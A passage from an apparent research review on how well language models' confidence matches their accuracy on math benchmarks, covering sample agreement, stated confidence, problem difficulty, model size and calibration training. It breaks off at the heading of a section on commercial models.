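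The same quantity g links agreement to the probability of the answer tokens. Before the model writes anything, g is the share that the majority answer would have among a very large number of samples. As the working proceeds, g moves towards 1 or 0, and by the last line the answer is almost determined. Agreement therefore measures the uncertainty at the start of a solution, whereas the probability of the answer tokens measures the uncertainty left at the end, which is as low after a mistake as after correct working.

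### Weak majorities after a chain of thought

The theory predicts that a chain of thought can break calibration, but not whether confidence will be too high or too low. In the experiments, base models that wrote out their working were underconfident on both mathematics sets. Their accuracy was higher than the agreement among their sampled answers, so their points lay above the diagonal of the reliability diagram.

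Majority voting explains the underconfidence on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often far from unanimous. A base model sampling at temperature 1 makes many slips, which produce many different wrong numbers. The right answer can therefore win with 11 votes out of 20, or even with six if the other 14 are scattered across different answers. If 100 problems each have an agreement of 0.55 and the majority answer is right on 95 of them, the model is underconfident by 40 percentage points.

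Instruction-tuned models with a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. So neither a chain of thought nor a majority vote guarantees underconfidence, which requires the correct answer to be the one the model gives most often.

### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited agreement on two difficult tests, the AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. In a university course, 53 participants each ran a set of questions through GPT-4.1 family models, using either two models or two prompts. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000 samples.

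On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases (95% interval 40% to 56%).

| Model | GPQA agreement | GPQA majority right | AIME agreement | AIME majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
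| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Agreement among repeated samples exceeds accuracy in every row on both tests, although only the mini and GPT-4.1 rows without a chain of thought cover the same questions. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than mini's did, but they were no more accurate.

Some of GPQA's false agreement comes from its format. Ding reordered the options of 48 questions and found that the models chose D too rarely, whatever it contained. Mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. A preference for a letter can make 50 samples agree even when the model doesn't know the subject. The AIME has no options, so this can't happen there, and agreement was much lower. Agreement also tracked correctness better on the AIME, where its rank correlation with whether the majority was right was between 0.31 and 0.59, compared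 with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA.

Ding counted AIME responses without a readable answer as wrong, and such responses were common among the confident errors, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from formatting. The participants also wrote their own prompts, and no one recorded the exact model versions. A smaller rerun with fixed versions gave the same pattern on GPQA, where agreement was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for mini, and both had 48% accuracy.

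Agreement between different models isn't a much more reliable sign that an answer is correct. Of the 15 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on ten. About five would have matched by chance, given how often each model chose each letter. A few of the questions may have a faulty answer key, which would also produce matching answers.

Zollo and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about agreement between samples. They compared each answer with 100 other samples and used the share that matched as its confidence. Across the nine reasoning models, ECE on mathematics averaged 0.037, about a third of the figure for token probabilities and the same as for a method trained using the answer key. On the question-answering sets, the ECE of the agreement method rose to 0.144.

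The two studies differ in several ways. Ding's main study included no models trained to reason, and GPQA and the AIME are much harder than GSM8K. The kind of mistake probably matters too. Agreement is a good guide to correctness when errors lead to different answers, as arithmetic slips do, but not when many solutions make the same mistake. For example, if the model finds only two of the counting problem's eight remainders in 16 of 20 runs, its agreement on the wrong answer, 28, will be 0.8.

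Measuring agreement also takes many times as much computing as producing a single answer. Zollo and colleagues reduced the computing with a method that needs no answer key. They ran each of 400 practice problems twice and recorded only whether the two answers matched. One comparison is weak evidence about its own problem, but among problems with similar token probabilities, the proportion of matches estimates their average agreement. They fitted a rising step function from token probability to that proportion, so a new problem needed only one solution. On mathematics, this lowered the ECE of token probabilities from 0.102 to 0.045. It could not improve the ranking of answers, because a rising function never reverses their order. When the practice problems came from GSM8K and the test problems from PolyMath, or the reverse, the method raised ECE to 0.140, from 0.101 for uncorrected token probabilities.

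### Opposite errors from the same solutions

Direct comparisons of all these methods on the same competition problems are rare. Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions and 50 AIME problems. On GPQA, their ECEs were 0.30, 0.32 and 0.39, and with so few questions, the differences in how well they predicted correctness could be due to chance. On the AIME, the model gave a readable stated confidence for only three problems, which leaves almost no data for the comparison.

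Different methods can give very different confidence values for the same model. Suppose a model generates 20 solutions to each problem on a test and writes "0.9" after each one. For every problem, 11 solutions reach the right answer and the rest reach scattered wrong answers. A single solution is right 55% of the time, so the stated confidence is 35 points too high. If the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.95, it is 40 points too high, while their raw product is near zero and so about 55 points too low. The majority answer is right on every problem, but only 55% of the solutions agree with it, so agreement is 45 points too low as a measure of confidence.

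Part of this spread arises because stated confidence and token probabilities apply to a single solution, whereas agreement usually applies to the majority answer, which is right more often. If the researcher attached the same 0.55 to each individual solution, it would be perfectly calibrated, even though the model and its answers would be unchanged.

Whether a model is overconfident therefore depends on how the researcher obtains the confidence and which answer it describes. A model whose stated confidence is too high may not be overconfident when confidence is measured by agreement among its samples, and base models that are underconfident under majority voting might not state cautious numbers if asked. On the AIME, however, the published errors are mostly toward overconfidence. Stated confidence and token probabilities were both far too high for Qwen3-8B, and agreement was too high for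 all the GPT-4.1 models.

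## Why overconfidence grows with problem difficulty

### One model on six tests

Mean confidence can't exceed 1, so a model that gets 90% of a test right can be overconfident by at most 10 points, while one that gets 20% right can be overconfident by 80. How much of that extra room overconfidence fills on a harder test depends on how far the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. For the stated confidence of the starting Qwen3-8B, Fan and colleagues report these results:

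| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Limit on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.1% | 0.118 | 0.94 |
| AMC 2023 | 59.9% | 0.329 | 0.93 |
| AMC 2024 | 50.3% | 0.416 | 0.92 |
| AIME 2024 | 24.0% | 0.660 | 0.90 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.2% | 0.714 | 0.89 |
| AIME 2026 | 13.6% | 0.751 | 0.89 |

The last column is accuracy plus ECE. This sum is an upper limit on mean confidence, and equals it if no bin is underconfident. From MATH-500 to AIME 2026, accuracy falls by 68.5 points, while the limit falls by about 5. Each AIME exam has 30 problems, so the differences between the three years could be noise, but the difference between the AIME and MATH-500 is far too large to be noise.

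The Brier scores confirm that the model's confidence stays high on the AIME, where it is about as confident in its wrong answers as it is on MATH-500. Most of each score comes from confident wrong answers, so dividing the score by the fraction of answers that are wrong gives roughly the mean squared confidence in those answers. On AIME 2026, the score is 0.691 and 86.4% of the answers are wrong, which gives 0.691/0.864 = 0.80, corresponding to a confidence of about 0.89. The same calculation gives about 0.92 on MATH-500, but that estimate is rougher because right answers contribute more to the score there.

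Rounding to a few high values is not the main reason overconfidence grows with difficulty. When Fan and colleagues average over the digit probabilities instead of reading the number the model wrote, the limit on mean confidence still falls only from 0.93 on MATH-500 to 0.87 on AIME 2026. The limit falls further when confidence is based on token probabilities over the whole solution. In Ma and colleagues' results for the same model, it falls from 0.92 on MATH-500 to 0.69 on AIME 2025, while accuracy falls from 85% to 20%.

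To stay calibrated, a model has to report lower confidence on harder tests, even if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on all of them. If right answers are twice as likely as wrong ones to have a confidence of 0.9 on both an easy and a hard test, Bayes' rule implies that 90% of the answers with that confidence are right when overall accuracy is 82.1%, but only 24% are right when it is 13.6%. A confidence of 0.9 is therefore 66 percentage points too high on the harder test.

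### Results on OlympiadBench

Few researchers have measured calibration on OlympiadBench. The fullest results come from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, which tested the starting Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics sets, again using stated confidence:

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Limit on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 0.034 | 0.98 |
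| MATH-500 | 84.5% | 0.133 | 0.98 |
| OlympiadBench | 61.4% | 0.333 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR, held-out problems | 61.0% | 0.339 | 0.95 |
| AIME 2024 | 48.2% | 0.425 | 0.91 |
| MinervaMath | 47.5% | 0.477 | 0.95 |
| AIME 2026 | 42.5% | 0.481 | 0.91 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 0.528 | 0.88 |

Qwen3-8B is equally accurate on OlympiadBench and the DeepScaleR problems, and its ECE is almost the same on both, which fits the general pattern. A program checked the answers and the model can't read images, so the OlympiadBench figures presumably include only text problems with a final answer.

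Confidence doesn't depend only on accuracy, though. The model's accuracy is about the same on AIME 2024 as on MinervaMath, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, but the limit on its mean confidence is 4 points lower on AIME. Its confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones much better on AIME, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.61. Perhaps AIME problems are easier to recognise as hard.

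The model's AIME accuracy in this table is two to three times what Fan and colleagues found. The two groups used different prompts and sampling settings, and it's unclear which matters most. Mean confidence had nearly the same range in both sets of results, from 0.88 to 0.91. So the model was less overconfident in this table because it solved more problems, not because it stated lower confidence. If its confidence reflected its chance of success, it should have been much lower in the set-up where the model solved 14% of AIME 2026 than in the one where it solved 43%.

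The paper reports OlympiadBench results for only one other model, Google's Gemma4-E2B after training with RLCR, which rewards accurate confidence. Its ECE was 0.078 on MATH-500, 0.177 on OlympiadBench and 0.303 on MinervaMath. Its AUROC was higher on OlympiadBench than on MATH-500 (0.83 against 0.75), so worse calibration on a harder test doesn't imply worse discrimination.

### The hard-easy effect

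Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. This is a stronger claim than saying that overconfidence grows with difficulty, which could be true even if people were slightly overconfident on easy questions.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and two small Llama models. They registered their analysis plan in advance but added the comparison between easy and hard tests later. Overall, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and SAT reading questions, where accuracy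 was much higher, every model except Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. The law school result covers only 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers dropped any question that at least one model had failed to answer in a usable format.

Figures for one model in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* imply that the same reversal occurs in mathematics. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B solves 90.8% of MATH-500 and 51.8% of MinervaMath, a drop of 39 points, but its mean confidence drops by only 9.7 points. Its ECE is 0.075 on MATH-500 and 0.231 on MinervaMath. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than ECE, so it is at least 83% on MATH-500 and at most 75% on MinervaMath. These limits are about 8 points apart and the two means are 9.7 points apart, so each mean must be very close to its limit. The model is therefore underconfident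 by about 7 points on MATH-500 and overconfident by about 22 on MinervaMath.

Agreement among samples showed the same reversal in the instruction-tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested with a chain of thought.

### How much of the effect is arithmetic

Part of the hard-easy effect would appear even in a model with no overall bias. Suppose a model solves 90% of the easy problems on a test and 30% of the hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so if its confidence is always 60%, it is calibrated on the test as a whole. But it is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the hard problems and underconfident by 30 points on the easy ones.

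The effect is smaller if confidence follows difficulty to some extent. Let p be the model's chance of solving a problem and m the average of p over the test. Suppose that each problem gets a single confidence c, and that c is calibrated on the test as a whole. The straight line that best predicts c from p is then

c = m + r(p − m), where r = Var(c)/Var(p).

Along this line, overconfidence is (1 − r)(m − p). The ratio r is 0 if confidence never changes, as in the example, and 1 if it always equals the true chance of success. With m = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the model has an average confidence of 0.45 on problems it solves 30% of the time, so it is overconfident on them by 0.15. It is underconfident by the same amount on problems it solves 90% of the time.

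Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation of why overconfidence grows with problem difficulty. On this view, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when problems get harder, accuracy falls more than confidence does.

Researchers can also create the effect by accident if they sort problems by difficulty using the same answers they use to measure accuracy. Suppose a model solves every problem in a set 60% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.6. With four attempts per problem, it will by chance get at most one right on 18% of the problems. A researcher who labels those problems "hard" will find the model overconfident on them by at least 35 percentage points, although they are no harder than the rest. Comparing MATH-500 with the AIME avoids this mistake because the models' answers don't affect which test a problem is in.

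Choosing benchmark problems that models fail can have a similar effect. An and colleagues kept a problem for AMO-Bench only if at least two advanced models failed to solve it in all three attempts. This selects problems with a low p, so by the formula above, a model calibrated on ordinary competition problems should be overconfident on the ones that remain.

### Evidence of a real failure

Regression to the mean can explain why the gap between confidence and accuracy differs between tests, but not why the starting Qwen3-8B is overconfident on average. If it were the whole explanation, overconfidence on hard problems and underconfidence on easy ones would cancel out over the full collection. When the six tests of Fan and colleagues are weighted equally, the model's accuracy averages 41% and the limit on its mean confidence averages 91%, a gap of about 50 points. The model would be calibrated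 on average only for a collection of problems that it solves about nine times out of ten, such as a mixture of GSM8K and MATH-500.

It also doesn't explain why confidence is such a noisy signal. A model may lack information about how hard a problem is, or it may have that information and not use it. To separate these possibilities, Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval, a test whose questions contain the information needed to judge their difficulty. The model gets a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within a given margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers can compare stated confidence with the correct value on every question and measure difficulty without relying on the models' answers.

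With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true chance of 92.0%. Widening the margin therefore raised their chance of being right by 82 points but their confidence by only 46.

For each model, Michael and colleagues also fitted a line predicting overconfidence from difficulty. A slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that it responds fully. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was almost the same at every difficulty, while DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.05. Missing information can't explain the chat models' results, because the prompt stated the margin and the reasoning models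 mostly used it.

Even a good solver may not know how hard a competition problem is before trying it, and models seem to judge this kind of difficulty poorly. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes models that took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each task. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their own success.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) used several kinds of self-assessment to predict how often 12 models would succeed on a standard and a hard set of tasks. Averaged across models, predictions based on the models' ratings of effort almost exactly matched the actual success rate on the standard tasks, but were 13 points too high on the hard tasks. All 12 models shifted towards overconfidence on the hard tasks, although Claude and one Qwen model remained slightly underconfident. This is close to what one would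 calculate if the ratings only partly tracked difficulty.

With training, a model can adjust its stated confidence to a test's difficulty much better than Qwen3-8B does by default. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy across the eight mathematics sets was 0.67 for a version of Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO. It was 0.996 for a version that was trained on examples with a wide range of confidence values before DCPO. The two versions had almost the same average accuracy, so the improvement did not come from solving more problems. Because there are only eight tests, three of which are AIME exams, the exact correlations matter less than the size of the difference.

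Training can also make a model underconfident on easy problems. After the extra stage alone, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.077 on AIME 2024 but 0.306 on GSM8K, where it solved 94.6% of the problems. At that accuracy, overconfidence can contribute at most about 0.054 to the ECE, so most of the 0.306 must come from underconfidence. The starting model, by contrast, was well calibrated on GSM8K and severely overconfident on the AIME.

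### When a model solves nearly every problem

The best score on AIME 2026 is 99.2%, or one wrong answer in 120. A model this accurate can't be overconfident by more than 0.8 percentage points on the exam. If it is confident in nearly all its answers, they fall in the top bin, and the reliability diagram has one point in the upper right corner.

That point is weak evidence about calibration. Even if the 120 answers were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the model's accuracy would run from 0.954 to 0.999, so we couldn't tell from the exam whether the model's confidence should be 0.96 or 0.995. AUROC would depend entirely on the confidence of the one wrong answer.

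A model that never expresses doubt can also have a low ECE on an easy test. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) reports results for four OpenAI reasoning models on GSM8K and on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions from many subjects. On GSM8K, o1 and o3-mini stated 100% confidence for nearly every answer, but their calibration error was only 4 points because about 96% of the answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same models were still more than 90% confident on average, and their calibration error was at least 80 points.

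An AIME diagram for o4-mini would be similarly uninformative. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) cites a score of 99.5% for the model on AIME 2025, so its confidence could be at most half a point too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, its confidence was 59 points too high.

Underconfidence, by contrast, is easy to detect on a test that a model has nearly mastered. On GSM8K, o3 was right 96.7% of the time, but its mean confidence was 84%. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence, its mean confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 points to 9. o3 didn't give the explanations, so the new wording alone must have caused these changes.

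### Frontier models on harder problems

The full results of Han and colleagues show how far each model's stated confidence fell between the two tests:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K confidence | Hard exam accuracy | Hard exam confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 8.0% | 93% |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 13.4% | 96% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 18.1% | 77% |
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 20.3% | 55% |

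When o1's accuracy fell by 88 points, its confidence fell by 7, a response about as weak as Qwen3-8B's. When o3's accuracy fell by 76 points, its confidence fell by 29, a much stronger response that still left it 35 points overconfident on the hard exam. On LifeEval, where the question shows the difficulty, o3's confidence changed by about 80% of the amount it should have. Its smaller adjustment on these math problems suggests that it has trouble judging difficulty when the question doesn't show it, though the two measurements aren't strictly comparable.

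A model can have lower average confidence on a hard test without being less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence on Humanity's Last Exam with random numbers from 0 to 100. For o3, the calibration error was 36 points with random numbers and 34 with its own confidence. The other three models had far larger errors with their own confidence than with random numbers. The accuracy of o3's answers showed no clear relation to its confidence, so o3 was better calibrated than the older models mainly because its confidence was spread over the whole scale.

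Researchers have usually tested models on harder competition problems without recording confidence. An and colleagues, for example, measured only accuracy on AMO-Bench. Whether a model looks overconfident on olympiad proofs also depends on how many marks count as success. The judges for *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) gave each proof up to seven marks. Suppose a model assigns every proof a confidence of 0.75, half of its proofs earn seven marks, and another quarter earn five or six. The model is calibrated if five or more marks count as success, but overconfident by 25 percentage points if only seven do.

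In May 2026, Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoided this problem by using proofs in a simple formal notation that a program can check. In one of their tasks, a model fills in the missing steps of a proof made of equations and states its confidence. The average calibration error was 0.12–0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the other models were overconfident when they stated high confidence. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that a simple confidence threshold is not a reliable way to decide which proofs to accept. Their results concern whether each step is valid, which the usual check of a final answer ignores. These results can't show how the same models would do on the AIME, where the problems and the models' accuracy are different.

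More recent models can still give nearly the same confidence to every answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of question answering, found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers in one condition a confidence of at least 90%. Its mean confidence was 98.5%, while 82.9% of the answers were right. The questions were not mathematical, but the result shows that a recent model can still be overconfident by more than 15 percentage points when its accuracy is fairly high.

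### Forecasts on open conjectures

In a November 2026 study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked a related model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, to pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. Unlike the confidence estimates in the rest of this section, these probabilities are forecasts that the model made before attempting a full solution.

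The model then worked on the conjectures for almost three weeks, with several instances running in parallel. Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 entries that were already solved or badly stated. The model resolved nine of the remaining 87, with proofs or counterexamples that the researchers checked in Lean.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
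| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The mean forecast was 61.7% and the success rate was 10.3%, so the model was overconfident by 51 percentage points. Its Brier score was 0.351. Always forecasting 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and always forecasting the true success rate would have scored 0.093.

This result is evidence of overconfidence even though the model chose its own problems. Selecting problems that models fail makes even a calibrated model look overconfident, but selecting problems by the model's forecasts does not. A calibrated model solves 60% of the problems to which it gives a 0.6 chance of success, and leaving out its other forecasts doesn't change that.

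The request for 100 conjectures is a more serious concern. If the model knew of only 20 that it had an even chance of resolving, it would have had to overstate its chances on the other 80 to complete the list. Even a forecast of 0.5 for every conjecture would have been 40 percentage points above the success rate, so the instructions could account for much of the gap. But the request didn't require any forecast above 0.5, so it can't explain the higher ones. The model gave 26 conjectures forecasts of at least 0.7, averaging 0.76, and resolved six of them, or 23%.

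Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a plausible reduction as a nearly complete proof. For instance, the model reduced the conjecture with a forecast of 0.9 to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. The setters of a competition problem know that it has a short solution, so reducing it to a simpler question usually completes most of the proof. An open conjecture may have no short solution, so a model that judges its chances by how promising its first steps look would be overconfident in this way.

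The forecasts contained some information. Of the 17 conjectures with a forecast of at least 0.75, four (24%) were successes, compared with five (7%) of the rest. AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes in total its standard error is about 0.10, so the true value could be close to chance. The successes also weren't independent, since one argument resolved two of the conjectures and another resolved three.

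## What changes with model size

Overconfidence shrinks on easier tests, and any given test is easier for a larger model. A larger model should therefore have a lower ECE on the same test even if its size has no effect on its confidence. "Larger models are better calibrated" can mean that they have a lower ECE, that they state lower confidence when they are wrong, or that their confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Higher accuracy alone can lower ECE, but the other two improvements depend on how the model assigns its confidence.

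### Three sizes of Qwen3

Fan and colleagues made the closest comparison on competition mathematics. They gave starting Qwen3 models of three sizes the same seven problem sets and asked them to state their confidence in the same way. The table shows averages over the seven sets.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Limit on mean confidence | Confidence when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 26.8% | 0.531 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.691 |
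| 4 billion | 42.5% | 0.468 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.641 |
| 8 billion | 44.0% | 0.474 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.640 |

As before, the limit is accuracy plus ECE, and the Brier score gives a rough, slightly high estimate of the confidence in wrong answers.

ECE is 0.057 lower at 8 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion, but accuracy is 17 points higher. If mean confidence had stayed at 0.80, ECE would have fallen to 0.36. Instead, mean confidence apparently rose by about 11 points, to 0.91, which offset two thirds of the effect of higher accuracy on ECE. Both confidence figures are upper limits, but for the 8B model's mean confidence to be as low as 0.80, underconfident bins would have to account for at least 0.057 of its ECE. That is unlikely for a model that rarely states a confidence below 0.5.

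The larger models were also more confident when they were wrong, at about 0.90 against 0.81. This gap is more serious than it looks because the 8B model solves many of the easier problems that the 1.7B model fails. Its remaining mistakes are on harder problems, where its confidence should be lower.

Discrimination got worse too, with AUROC falling from 0.691 to 0.640, but the smallest model probably gets so few AIME answers right that its AUROC is uncertain.

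The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. When Fan and colleagues averaged over the digit probabilities instead of taking the number the model wrote, AUROC rose with size, from 0.717 to 0.765 and then 0.772. The larger models therefore have more information about which of their answers are right, but the written number conveys less of it. Perhaps they write the same one or two high values more often, which would produce more ties. Even with averaging, the larger models are not more cautious, since the limit on mean confidence still rises, from about 0.83 to 0.88.

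### Qwen3-14B and a Llama model

Ma and colleagues tested a larger Qwen3 model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but they don't state in their table which kind of confidence it uses. The AMC figures discussed earlier suggest that it uses token probabilities, and the results on the other tests are consistent with this. All the models below are starting models.

| Test | ECE, Qwen3-8B, stated | ECE, Qwen3-8B, tokens | ECE, Qwen3-14B | ECE, Llama 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, Llama 8B |
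|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.115 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.481 | 89.3% | 21.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.534 | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.710 | 32.5% | 3.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.665 | 0.486 | 0.452 | 0.645 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 0.370 | 0.204 | 0.189 | 0.635 | 65.7% | 8.9% |
| AMC 2024 | 0.492 | 0.329 | 0.267 | 0.670 | 57.8% | 7.8% |

On every test, the 14B model's ECE is much closer to the 8B model's ECE for token-based confidence than to its ECE for stated confidence. If the 14B figures were for stated confidence, the limit on mean confidence on AMC 2023 would have fallen from 0.99 at 8B to 0.85 at 14B, the opposite of the trend from 1.7B to 8B.

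Average ECE falls only slightly, from 0.311 for the 8B model's token-based confidence to 0.290 for the 14B model, while average accuracy rises from 49% to 54%. Using the 8B model's stated confidence, which has an average ECE of 0.435, would make the effect of size look much larger. The limit on mean confidence is higher for the 14B model on all five tests. On AIME 2024, the 14B model solves more problems than the 8B model, but its ECE is slightly worse. Each of these differences is small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that the larger model is more cautious.

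The Llama model has about as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but twice the average ECE, at 0.628. It solves only 8% of the problems on average, and it isn't more confident than Qwen3-8B. The upper limit on its mean confidence averages 0.71, against 0.80 for Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2025 it got nothing right, so its ECE equals its mean confidence, 0.645, and its AUROC is undefined. The difference in ECE between these two 8B models is about 15 times the difference between the 8B and 14B Qwen models. Developers use different training data and different later stages of training, so in a chart that mixed model families, the effects of those choices would look like effects of size.

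### After further training

Further training affects small and large models differently. After GRPO, which rewards only correct answers, Fan and colleagues' three Qwen3 models had ECEs of 0.391, 0.221 and 0.174, in order of increasing size. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 46% to 72%, and the limit on mean confidence again rose, from 0.85 to 0.89.

Larger models are no longer better calibrated after training with methods that target the stated confidence. ECE was 0.145, 0.186 and 0.167 after RLCR, and 0.203, 0.220 and 0.222 after DCPO, although the largest model solved about 20 percentage points more problems than the smallest. This is expected, because when confidence follows accuracy, higher accuracy no longer narrows the gap between them.

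Fan and colleagues report that their method's advantage over RLCR widens as models grow. Most of the widening occurs between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, where their method's ECE stays level (0.115 and 0.116) and RLCR's gets worse. These results come from single training runs, and three runs of RLCR at 8 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 0.012.

Sun and colleagues, who also rewarded accurate confidence, did find lower ECE in larger models:

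| ReFIne model | ECE, AIME 2024 | ECE, MATH-500 | AUROC, AIME 2024 | AUROC, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.305 | 0.080 | 0.795 | 0.726 |
| 4B | 0.204 | 0.042 | 0.872 | 0.757 |
| 8B | 0.179 | 0.032 | 0.763 | 0.713 |

AUROC shows no such trend, and the 8B model has the lowest value on both tests. The training recipe may also have favoured the largest model. Before reinforcement learning, all three models learned to imitate solutions and confidence scores written by Qwen3-8B, using only solutions that reached a correct answer. A confidence score that matches the 8B model's chance of success is too high for a 1.7B model that fails more often. Reinforcement learning could only partly correct this, and Qwen3-8B had failed most of the 2,000 problems used in that stage.

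### Small models on other subjects

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared more model sizes than any study of competition problems has, but used multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. The 11 instruction-tuned models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options because the correct one always came first in the version used, which would have inflated the score of any model that tended to choose A.

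Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, with little change across sizes. Accuracy rose with size in each family, and ECE mostly fell as accuracy approached that fixed level of confidence. Shen concludes that larger models are better calibrated because they are right more often, and that they don't hedge more. The Qwen2.5 results on ARC-Challenge illustrate this:

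| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Limit on mean confidence | ECE after correction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.83 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.88 | 0.091 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.92 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.94 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

ECE doesn't fall with every increase in model size. The 3B model is more accurate than the 1.5B model but has a slightly higher ECE, because confidence increased more than accuracy did.

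The corrected ECE comes from Platt scaling, which replaces each confidence c with

σ(a × logit(c) + b),

where logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)), σ is the inverse of the logit, and Shen fitted a and b to 200 questions with known answers. The correction nearly eliminates the effect of size on ECE: the 0.5B model ends up with a lower ECE than the 14B model. It needs the constant b to do so. Temperature scaling, a common method that only divides the logit by a number, can never move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. It left the 0.5B model with an ECE of 0.168, close to the 0.163 by which 0.5 exceeds the model's accuracy.

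Platt scaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so it can't improve AUROC. In the Qwen2.5 family, AUROC rose with size, from 0.522 to 0.655 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. This is the best evidence that larger models' stated confidence better separates correct answers from incorrect ones. But Gemma 3 12B, which answered 89% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, had an AUROC of 0.509, slightly lower than the 0.516 of Gemma 3 1B.

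Shen also looked for confidence thresholds above which the error rate was below 20% with 95% statistical confidence. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had one, all with the 7B or 14B Qwen model. In two of these, the model's error rate on the whole test was already below 13%, and nearly every answer passed the threshold. Filtering by stated confidence made much difference only for the 14B model on TruthfulQA, where 44% of the answers passed and the error rate fell from 21.5% to 14.2%.

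### Commercial models

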